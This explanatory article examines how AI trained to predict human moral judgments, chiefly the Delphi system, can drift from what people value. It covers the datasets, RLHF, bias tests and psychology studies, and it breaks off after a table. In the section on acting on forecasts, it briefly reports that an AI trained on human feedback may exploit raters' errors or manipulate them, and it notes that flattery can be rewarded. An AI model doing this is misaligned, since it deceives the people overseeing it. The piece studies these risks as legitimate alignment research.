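# AI Trained to Predict Human Moral Judgments: How a Proxy for Ethics Can Drift from What People Value

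## What people say, what they value, and what an AI is trained to predict

Engineers can train an AI system to predict moral judgments. They collect many answers people have given to questions about right and wrong, then adjust the system until its answers match. Such a system may advise people, filter other software, or rank options. But it learns to match what people say, which only imperfectly expresses what they care about. This difference is a long-standing concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

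In October 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote about this problem in a Vox article, *How Well Can an AI Mimic Human Ethics?* Her example was Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on internet text and then on the moral verdicts of paid online workers. Many of its answers were unremarkable, such as that cheating on your wife "is wrong" and that shooting someone in self-defence is "okay". But when asked "should I commit genocide if it makes everybody happy", Delphi answered "you should."

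About a week later, Jack Dunhill (2021) reported in *"Ethical AI" Trained To Offer Moral Advice Descends Into Giving Genocide The OK* that Delphi no longer endorsed genocide. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Delphi's developers Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier answer to the training data, which contained few trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good". They collected new verdicts from crowdworkers on queries that the public version had got wrong, and trained an improved model on them. This is a sensible repair, but it can only correct mistakes that somebody has noticed.

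Piper did not conclude from the blunder that the approach was hopeless. She recounts that many AI researchers had long assumed they would have to build reasoning into a machine explicitly, much as early text generators ran on hand-written rules of syntax. The success of systems that merely predict text had made this less obvious. She describes systems like Delphi as "just predictors of how human users respond to questions", in which any real capacity for ethical reasoning would be incidental. But she also argues that training favours whatever approach predicts well, and that as accuracy rises, this might include an in-depth understanding of human ethics.

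Philosophers have since distinguished moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes the distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem" in which a model may imitate the outward form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on tests of moral competence, told his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

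*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) offers the analogy of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so the system would give that wrong answer whenever they would. The paper concludes that perfect prediction would not demonstrate mathematical competence. This is compatible with Piper's more hopeful view, since a system might well need to understand division to predict exactly where people go wrong. But it would still give the wrong answer, because that is the accurate prediction. So even if learning to predict moral judgments does produce an understanding of ethics, the training doesn't reward the system for reporting what it understands instead of what people would say.

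Piper next claims that differences between what the AI measures and what people really care about could grow once such systems are used outside the laboratory. People might rely on AI to evaluate new inventions, pick out promising research, and make investments that others read as signs of a product's quality. If a slightly wrong score leads to an investment, the next buyer or investor may take that investment as a sign of quality and be influenced by it.

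Finally, Piper expected AI systems to improve greatly and stop making mistakes as absurd as the genocide answer. She argued that their remaining errors would be harder to notice, so people's failure to spot any would not show that the systems had none. She based all of these claims on one vivid case and ran no tests, and she presented the claim about magnified differences as a possibility. The evidence for each claim has to be assessed separately.

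### Targets, proxies and the gap between them

A school wants its pupils to learn, so learning is its *target*. It can't measure learning directly, so it sets an exam and uses the mark as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. One pupil understands fractions well but misreads two questions and scores 60. Another has memorised last year's paper, which resembles this year's, and scores 85. The *gap* is the difference between the mark and what the pupil has learned. The mark can be too low, as it is for the first pupil, or too high, as it is for the second.

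A mother is asked whether the school is good, and she says yes because its average marks are high. Her answer is a *judgment*, which is what a person says when asked whether something is right, good, or better than an alternative. She cares that her son learns to think and does not dread Monday mornings, and those concerns are among her *values*. Her judgment expresses them imperfectly, because she has never sat in on a lesson and may be repeating what the neighbours told her.

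An AI trained on the answers of ten thousand parents would probably predict her "yes". That prediction can be a poor guide to the good of the children for two reasons. First, it may not match what parents would say, though this error tends to shrink with more data and better models. Second, what parents say may not match what they care about. Better prediction doesn't fix this second problem, because a system that predicts parents' answers more accurately also reproduces their mistakes more accurately.

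This way of speaking assumes that there are values that a judgment can fail to match, and philosophers dispute how settled those values are. May and his co-authors describe a "problem of pluralism", because morality varies considerably between cultures and between areas of life. Where people's values differ, the size of a gap depends on whose values one measures against. The idea of a gap still makes sense without a theory of universal values. The mother herself would agree that she had been wrong about the school if she found her son miserable there.

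Jiang and colleagues write that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments rather than to prescribe a "moral truth". An answer that reproduces a common prejudice meets that aim, but it is a failure if a user takes it as advice.

### Learning to predict a label

Supervised learning, the more direct of the two kinds of training that matter here, teaches a model from examples with answers attached. Delphi's developers used this method. People read a short description of an act and give a verdict, or *label*, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The model is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers.

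Training then repeats a short cycle. The model takes in a description and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's label. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, while a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.61. The program then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to the next examples. After training, the engineers check the model on examples they held back.

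With enough varied examples, a model can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down as rules. Delphi outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news", though its developers never had to program a principle about when honesty matters more than loyalty.

But the label is the calculation's only measure of right and wrong. A hasty worker's verdict counts as much as a thoughtful one's, unless the engineers weight or filter the data. When a question is unlike anything in the data, the penalty has never directly shaped the answer, which comes from patterns that worked on other questions. A plausible explanation for the genocide answer is that phrases like "makes everybody happy" usually accompany acts that people approve of, and Delphi had seen too few examples in which such a phrase should not change the verdict.

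### Learning from comparisons

For many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, labels are hard to collect because it is unclear what the right label would be. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries out actions and receives a number, the *reward*, for how well it did. Somebody has to supply the rule that sets the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what rule would suit a robot that helps people around the house, and there is no obvious answer. It is much easier to watch the robot do the job twice and say which attempt was better.

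Christiano and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one, marked them as equal, or said they could not be compared. The researchers then fitted a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number, to these choices. They interpreted the function as a predictor of preferences. Like Delphi, a reward model predicts human judgments, but it predicts which of two things a person would choose.

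Language-model developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model on examples of questions and good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train the reward model, usually a copy of the same language model with a small added part that outputs a single number for any answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step repeats many times, without a person reading each answer.

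The fitting of the reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r_A for the score of answer A and r_B for the score of answer B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The reward model thus forecasts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. If a rater does choose A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other or even into the opposite order.

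The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent as scores of 2 and 1, as Lambert notes, so a score of 12 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the raters' choices show only which one they found less bad.

The formula also assumes that each answer has some underlying strength and that human choices are a noisy reflection of it. This works for random slips, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also adjusted their model for raters who err at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. But a leaning that raters share does not cancel out. If 73 in 100 raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, the fitted model will score the flattering one a point higher, just as it would if flattery made an answer better, because the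 comparisons are the same in both cases.

One variant of this recipe, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers also increasingly train with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. These rewards avoid the problem of raters' leanings, but they require a reliable check. Ethics has no such check, so a system learning it has to rely on human judgments somewhere, either as labels or as comparisons.

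### Forecasting a judgment and acting on the forecast

Delphi and a reward model both output predictions, and people can use these predictions in two different ways. A sociologist might use Delphi to estimate how Americans would react to a list of ordinary situations. The situations come from real life, Delphi has no influence over which ones are included, and its errors only make the estimates less accurate. If it is right nine times in ten, the sociologist can allow for that error rate.

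The other use is to choose among options by their predicted ratings. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi this way. A text generator proposed several ways to continue a story, and they selected the sentence that Delphi rated most morally positive. Training a language model against a reward model is the same kind of use on a much larger scale. The cases are then no longer independent of the predictor, because the system searches for whatever scores highest. An option can score highest because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. A predictor that is accurate on ordinary cases may therefore be a poor guide to the unusual ones that a search turns up.

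The school has the same problem. A head teacher can learn something about how the year went from the exam marks. But if she pays teachers by the marks, some will drill pupils on old papers, and the marks will rise faster than the learning does, even though the exam is no worse than it was the year before. This effect is known as Goodhart's law.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that an AI system trained on human feedback may learn to exploit errors in its raters' judgment, or gain an incentive to manipulate them into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. They say researchers still debate how well the method serves alignment, but they consider it an early step in the right direction, since human feedback is often closer to the true objective than a reward rule that an engineer writes by hand. Piper's examples of inventions, investments and research use prediction in the same way, because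 what receives money or attention depends on a high score.

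## How Delphi learned to predict moral judgments

Delphi is the clearest case to examine because its developers published its data, its code and many of its mistakes. Some of the data came from ETHICS, an earlier dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to measure how well a language model predicts moral judgments that most people share.

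### The ETHICS dataset

Online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples in ETHICS. Other workers labelled each example again, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Some longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 per cent of the voters agreed. ETHICS therefore tests whether a model can predict verdicts that hardly anyone disputes, and a high score is no evidence of how the model would do on harder cases.

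The five parts of the ETHICS dataset draw on different traditions in moral philosophy. In the justice part, the model judges whether an explanation is reasonable, such as a volunteer no longer giving a homeless woman extra food because she has found a job and rented a flat. In the deontology part, named after the ethics of duties and rules, it judges whether an excuse is fair, such as refusing to walk the dog because "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago". In the virtue part, it decides whether a trait such as "honest" fits someone's behaviour. In the utilitarianism part, it ranks two situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them. In the commonsense part, it decides whether a narrator has done something clearly wrong.

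The researchers trained several models on part of the data and tested them on the rest. They also made a hard test by filtering out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. The table gives the percentage scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best average.

| Part | Random guessing | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
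| Virtue | 8.2 | 64.1 | 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 71.0 | 47.9 |

In the justice, deontology and virtue parts, a model earned credit only if it answered a whole group of related questions correctly. Random guessing gets four yes/no questions right one time in 16, which explains the 6.3 per cent. The commonsense part had no such rule, but the score still fell from 85.1 to 59.0 on the hard test. Much of the apparent skill probably came from cues in the wording.

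For the utilitarian part, the researchers used the same kind of formula that fits a reward model to comparisons. The scores ordered many situations sensibly, but one model rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and rated the death of everyone on Earth as less bad than a severe car accident. The models were also poor at identifying controversial cases. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had split the Reddit voters and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. The best model was less certain about the controversial story in about 69 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50.

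### Compiling the Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues combined the short commonsense examples from ETHICS with three other datasets to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments. The largest share came from Social Chemistry, which contains everyday situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories, along with rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about them. Each rule consists of a verdict and an action, such as "it's rude" and "running the blender at 5am". Moral Stories contains short narratives in which a character follows or breaks a norm. Social Bias Frames contains online posts labeled for offensiveness, and Jiang and colleagues rephrased each post as the act of saying or posting it.

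The total of 1.7 million is larger than the number of verdicts people gave. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer account of the project, breaks the total down by source. About 1.45 million of the 1.67 million examples, or 87 per cent, came from Social Chemistry, which has only 292,000 rules of thumb. The developers used templates to turn these into more examples, combining an action with its background, rephrasing statements as questions, and reversing verdicts to create false claims. From "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for example, they made "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the correct answer "no, it is kind". This teaches a model to handle different wordings, but it adds no new moral opinions.

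### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues call writing moral principles into a system the top-down approach, and give two reasons for working from the bottom up, by training on a large collection of people's verdicts. First, general rules conflict in real situations. For example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying, but telling the truth breaks a rule against hurting loved ones. Second, researchers who choose the principles impose their own values, while using other people's verdicts leaves less to the researchers' discretion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach still involved some value-laden choices.

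Jiang and colleagues find a precedent for Delphi in the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in 1951. Rawls imagined collecting many people's judgments of many moral cases and looking for patterns in them. A theorist would then state these patterns as general principles and apply them to new cases. Rawls never carried this out, and it would hardly have been feasible at the time. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way to do it at scale.

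The parallel with Rawls is incomplete, because he wanted principles that a theorist could state. Delphi's patterns are spread over billions of numbers, so nobody can read them directly, and later researchers needed a separate study to estimate them. Rawls also came to think that collecting judgments was not enough, since a whole population can share a prejudice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and common opinion correcting each other. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the bottom-up half, which is drawn from people's judgments.

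### From question to answer

The developers started with UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on common-sense questions. They chose it because moral judgments often depend on facts. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires some knowledge of electricity. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours.

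Delphi takes two kinds of input. It accepts or rejects a claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", with a short explanation, here "no, women can". It gives a free-form answer to a situation or a question about one. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license", it outputs "it is irresponsible". With each free-form answer, it also produces one of three labels: positive, negative, or discretionary, meaning the choice is up to the person.

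People often disagree about whether an act is good or merely acceptable, so for part of the scoring the developers merged two of the three labels, positive and discretionary, and checked only whether Delphi had separated wrong acts from the rest.

### How well it predicted

Delphi reached 92.8 per cent agreement with crowdworkers on Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. For each of 1,000 sampled examples, three workers judged whether the written answer was plausible, and the majority decided. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, reached 60.2 per cent, and its successors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 79.4 and 79.5 per cent.

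Those three models answered without seeing any examples. When GPT-3's prompt included examples from the Norm Bank, its accuracy rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent, above GPT-4's. So part of Delphi's lead came from having learned what kind of answer the crowd would give. Delphi scored 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, and 93.2 per cent after training on all of them. This suggests that the base model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text, and that the Norm Bank mainly refined that knowledge.

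Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations to test whether Delphi could account for added context. For example, skipping work is "wrong", but skipping it when you are sick is "okay". Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3. When context changed the workers' verdict on a simpler situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it moved by the same amount. A system that only looked up familiar phrases would have difficulty doing this.

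But members of the public, who typed more than four million queries into the online demonstration, soon found inputs that the developers had not thought of. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report in an article for the Carnegie Council that Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. An early version also called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Allen and Karlan attribute this to workers' dislike of violence, which Delphi applied without the common-sense knowledge that mashing doesn't harm potatoes.

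### How newer models compare

Jiang and colleagues took GPT-4's score of 79.5 per cent as evidence that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. That comparison is now dated, and later work gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four smaller models on 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank. Their method needs no human labels. It searches for a set of true/false answers that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. For every model, the answers matched the Norm Bank's labels at least 81 per cent of the time, about as often as when the models were trained on human labels. The models had evidently learned much of this from general text, though that text may have included some of the datasets themselves.

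Stronger models do not score well on all the data used to build Delphi. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since surpassed, on 400 examples from each of three datasets. It chose the right action in 98.8 per cent of the Moral Stories examples, where one of two actions is plainly the moral one. It scored 67.4 per cent on the four parts of ETHICS other than commonsense. On Social Chemistry, where the answer had to match one of five grades from "very bad" to "very good", it scored 51.9 per cent.

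These low scores are weak evidence of moral ignorance. In 88 per cent of the virtue questions, the correct answer was that the trait did not apply. GPT-5 too often answered that it did and scored 40 per cent, less than it would have scored by always answering "no". In a smaller trial with 100 commonsense questions, GPT-5 scored 82 per cent, and some of the apparent errors were cautious answers like "morally questionable" that the scoring program could not read. On a five-point scale, a model can agree with the workers that an act is rude and still choose a different grade. A system trained on a particular crowd's labels learns how that crowd grades, and a more capable model without that training cannot be expected to grade the same way.

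Researchers now use the same material to test reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) turns ETHICS and Moral Stories into pairs of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and counts how often a reward model scores the acceptable one higher. The Moral Stories pairs leave out the sentence that states the norm, so the model has to infer it.

### Human rights, and whose judgments these are

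To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues took 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and inserted 213 descriptions of people into each. This produced 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the prompts, or about 105. It made no errors about sexual orientation or gender, but 6 per cent of its answers about social class were wrong, including answers about poor, homeless and wealthy people.

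The developers then added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", and the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Without "should", the statement can be read as a claim about what poor people can in fact do, which is false in many places. Some of the 105 failures may therefore be accurate statements about an unjust world. This does not explain the remaining failures, which concerned groups such as homeless people and people from North Korea.

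When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the prompts to their four models, the versions trained as chatbots failed on 9.85 per cent of them, several times Delphi's rate. The wording with "should" again produced fewer errors. Delphi may have benefited from the Social Bias Frames dataset, which its developers included to counter prejudice.

The Norm Bank's verdicts came mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The developers inherited these verdicts from older datasets and had no access to the original workers, so they could only repeat the demographic details that earlier papers reported. The workers' background shows in Delphi's answers about other countries. Delphi calls eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean, though it correctly treats greeting with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam.

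How much such differences matter depends on the questions. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked Indian workers to label the commonsense test, the workers agreed with the existing labels 93.9 per cent of the time, but the researchers had selected those questions for being uncontroversial. Collecting data elsewhere also has limits. *JETHICS* (2025), which presents a Japanese ethics dataset, cautions that a high score does not guarantee that a model understands Japanese morality or is morally appropriate.

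### Which principles Delphi picked up

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested whether Delphi had learned any general principles, which agreement rates do not show. They gave it two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Delphi could only agree, disagree or stay neutral, so they rewrote each item in several ways and averaged the results.

Delphi's answers to a 44-item scale gave the most weight to autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), then to religious purity, and the least to community. On another questionnaire, care and fairness scored higher than authority, purity and loyalty. Delphi fully agreed that everyone's welfare counts equally, and it rejected every item that justified harming someone for a greater good. Psychologists associate this profile with young, liberal, highly educated people in Western countries. The Norm Bank's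 workers fit that description fairly well, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers reflect those workers' views.

The profile predicted some of Delphi's verdicts on concrete cases but not others. Delphi rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar that would kill five people, and it gave the same verdict in eight other dilemmas about sacrificing one person for many. But it accepted pulling a switch that would kill one worker instead of five. People who care mainly about autonomy tend not to condemn disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, yet Delphi called all five such cases wrong. It also gave inconsistent answers within a questionnaire. It always agreed that an act in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong, but mostly disagreed when the researchers replaced the scriptures with religious tradition.

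Delphi also confused morality with taste. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. People had rated these acts as hardly wrong at all, but Delphi called 11 of them wrong. This is probably because Delphi was trained on the Norm Bank, whose compilers deliberately combined moral and social norms. They accept recent arguments in psychology that there is no coherent line between the two. Training on "it's rude" and "it's wrong" together gave Delphi little basis for distinguishing them.

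Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires are imperfect. Psychologists designed them for people, and Delphi's answers changed with the phrasing. It agreed with every statement in one section and with almost every rewording, so the researchers had to compare how consistently it rejected mild contradictions.

### Two repairs

The developers' simpler fix was Delphi+, which was trained on the Norm Bank and a set of corrected answers. The corrections covered 78,131 questions from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality, and at least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each. Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.7 per cent on the human-rights prompts, compared with 1.3 per cent for Delphi. When the prompts were worded with "should", the rate fell from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The new data concentrated on identity, so the test measured improvement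 on the kind of question the developers had set out to help Delphi answer.

The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given the event "shooting a bear to save your child", the system generates paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and splits the event into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi rates all of these as positive, neutral or negative. Another model, trained on 1.33 million items of everyday knowledge, infers what the event is likely to involve, such as killing or protecting someone. The system then applies rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, including not to kill, cause pain or deceive.

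These ratings will often conflict, so the system looks for the most consistent selection. Each rating i has a weight w_i, and x_i is 1 if the system keeps the rating and 0 if it drops it. For each pair of conflicting ratings i and j, x_ij is 1 if the system drops at least one of them and 0 if it keeps both. The system chooses the selection that maximises

Σ w_i x_i + Σ x_ij

where the first sum covers all ratings and the second covers all conflicting pairs. Dropping a rating costs its weight and earns one point for each conflict that this removes. Delphi's ratings of the event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its ratings of the fragments and the results of the rules have a weight of 1. Dropping one of the heavier ratings therefore pays only if it conflicts with at least four ratings that stay. The final verdict is the majority among the ratings that remain, which for the bear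 is neutral.

Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally charged demonstration questions that had been difficult for Delphi. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on these questions and 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples. It also lets a person trace a verdict back to the ratings behind it and change a rule that gives bad results. However, the researchers had to choose the rules and weights themselves, and the bottom-up approach was meant to minimise such choices. They say they picked Gert's principles to show that the method works, without endorsing his theory, and that other rules could replace them.

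### Describing or prescribing

The developers defend Delphi mainly by saying that it aims to describe people's moral judgments. They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, without claiming that those people were right. In the 2021 account, they add that Rawls and others believed such a description could lead to conclusions about how people ought to act. The developers say this would take further arguments, which they do not attempt. By 2025 they were also saying that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions.

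This answers the charge that the developers claimed to have solved ethics, but it does less to address how people would use the system. Allen and Karlan worried that ordinary users would credit a program named after an oracle with moral authority. The developers added a disclaimer to the demonstration, and then terms that users had to accept, but only after the embarrassing answers had spread. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that the developers blurred the line between describing and prescribing by presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgment.

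Delphi also falls short as a description of people's moral views. Fraser and colleagues note that an early version reportedly answered "It's murder" to the input "aborting a baby", while a later one answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59 per cent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent thought it should be illegal. Neither answer describes that division. A model that predicted the share of people on each side would describe it better, and Fraser and colleagues mention research that takes this approach.

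The developers tested Delphi against two standards. The 92.8 per cent score measures agreement with crowdworkers, while the human-rights test measures agreement with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If most workers had doubted that homeless people have some right, a perfect predictor of their judgments would have failed the second test. Jiang and colleagues justify correcting such biases by saying that it could be useful for a range of applications. But if a system reproduces a crowd's judgments only where its developers find them acceptable, it no longer purely describes the crowd.

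## Where human judgments depart from human values

Many of Delphi's failures were prediction errors, answers that most people would have rejected. If a later system always predicted exactly what a chosen person, or the majority of a chosen crowd, would say about any question of right and wrong, its answers could still lead people away from what they care about, because people's own judgments sometimes do.

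### Missing facts

People often misjudge an act because they are wrong about its effects. Imagine a couple choosing between a small flat near work and a large house an hour away. Both say the house is better for the family. In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker recalls research on how badly people predict what will make them happy. The speaker remembers it finding that a long daily commute affects happiness far more than people expect, while a crippling injury usually affects it less in the long run. This recollection is not firm evidence. But if it holds for this couple, they want a happy family life and have endorsed the option that would make their family less happy. A model that predicted their judgment perfectly would also rate the house as better.

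More information usually helps with such errors, but it doesn't always settle what a person values. The same speaker describes a day at a theme park where queues took up 95 per cent of the time but only about 30 per cent of the memory. A visitor who rates the day while queuing will probably score it lower than one who rates it a week later, though neither is wrong about the facts.

### How the question shapes the answer

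Irrelevant details can also change a judgment. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The paper also cites evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Presumably people don't want their social security number or the order of questions to determine what they value.

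A similar effect appears when people apply rules. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited online workers to label them. Some workers saw only the list of features and marked which ones were present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker marked any feature. Other workers read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled each item in each way.

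Workers who marked features produced more violations under all four rules than workers who judged violations directly, so judging a violation involves more than spotting the features. The average share of workers finding a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the feature-marking group for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two groups differed by a statistically significant margin on 37.8 per cent of the individual meals, and on about 63 per cent of the meals that had divided the workers who marked features.

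The difference remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a further group what the features were for, without showing them the rule. Knowing the setting therefore does not seem to fully explain it, though people may judge a short skirt differently when they have an office in mind. The researchers also trained AI models on each set of labels. Under every rule, the models trained on feature labels found more violations than people did.

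The experiment doesn't establish which group was right. A landlord might want the dog code applied to the letter. But if the landlord wants to exclude only the dogs that people would judge to break the code, a model trained on features will exclude too many. Delphi's developers took a similar shortcut when they turned labels of whether posts were offensive into moral judgments about posting them. A worker who finds a post offensive may not think writing it was wrong, so this step may have taught Delphi to condemn more than the workers would have.

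### Looking good, and living with the result

Answers can also depend on how people want to be seen. If asked how much a hospital should spend to save one child with leukaemia, many people would probably say that no sum is too large. They may sincerely care about the child, but they also know that naming a figure would sound callous. The same people may support a limited health budget because other patients need treatment too. A system that learned "no sum is too large" as a principle could leave nothing for those patients.

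Researchers can look for such differences by putting people in a situation instead of describing it. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) reports an experiment at Ghent University based on the trolley problem, the runaway-streetcar dilemma on which Fraser and colleagues later tested Delphi. Each of 192 students faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. An experimenter said that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

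Thirty-four per cent of the students who read the description said they would not press the button, while only 16 per cent of those who faced the mice did not press it. All the students had rated ten written dilemmas, and those ratings predicted answers to the described mouse dilemma but not choices in the laboratory. The ratings did predict how uncomfortable students felt in the laboratory and how much they doubted their decision. Bostyn suggests that inexperience may lead people to misjudge imagined situations, or that people may use hypothetical answers to signal virtue, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

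There are two reasons for caution. Students put the chance that no shock would come at 55 per cent on average, so they did not fully believe the choice was real. The ten written dilemmas also asked which option was appropriate, while the laboratory recorded what people did, and people can act against their own moral judgment. The difference between their answers and their actions may then come from weakness or pressure in the moment, in which case the hypothetical answer could be the better guide to what they value.

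A later experiment used human volunteers and a milder shock. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early account of it, 438 participants each chose whether to let two people receive a shock or to give it to a third. Hypothetical answers did predict real choices this time, but only "moderately", according to a newer version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the mouse study alone suggested, which is that stated judgments predict conduct to some extent but leave much of it unexplained.

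Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay about the experiment, Bostyn quotes a participant who thought the two people were better off because "they have each other". Short written dilemmas rarely mention who suffered last time or who is sitting alone, so a system could predict people's answers to them perfectly without learning how people weigh these details.

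### Judging the person, the machine or its makers

Even a sincere and informed moral judgment may be about the wrong question. Delphi learned mostly from judgments about what people do, but an engineer who wants to know how a machine should act might need different judgments. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested whether people judge machines' actions differently from people's.

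Researchers asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. The train can be diverted onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the first version, a repairman was at the switch, and in the second, an advanced robot was. The third added that company engineers had programmed the robot, and the fourth asked participants to judge the engineers for programming it to divert the train. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

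| Who was judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9 | 65.3 |

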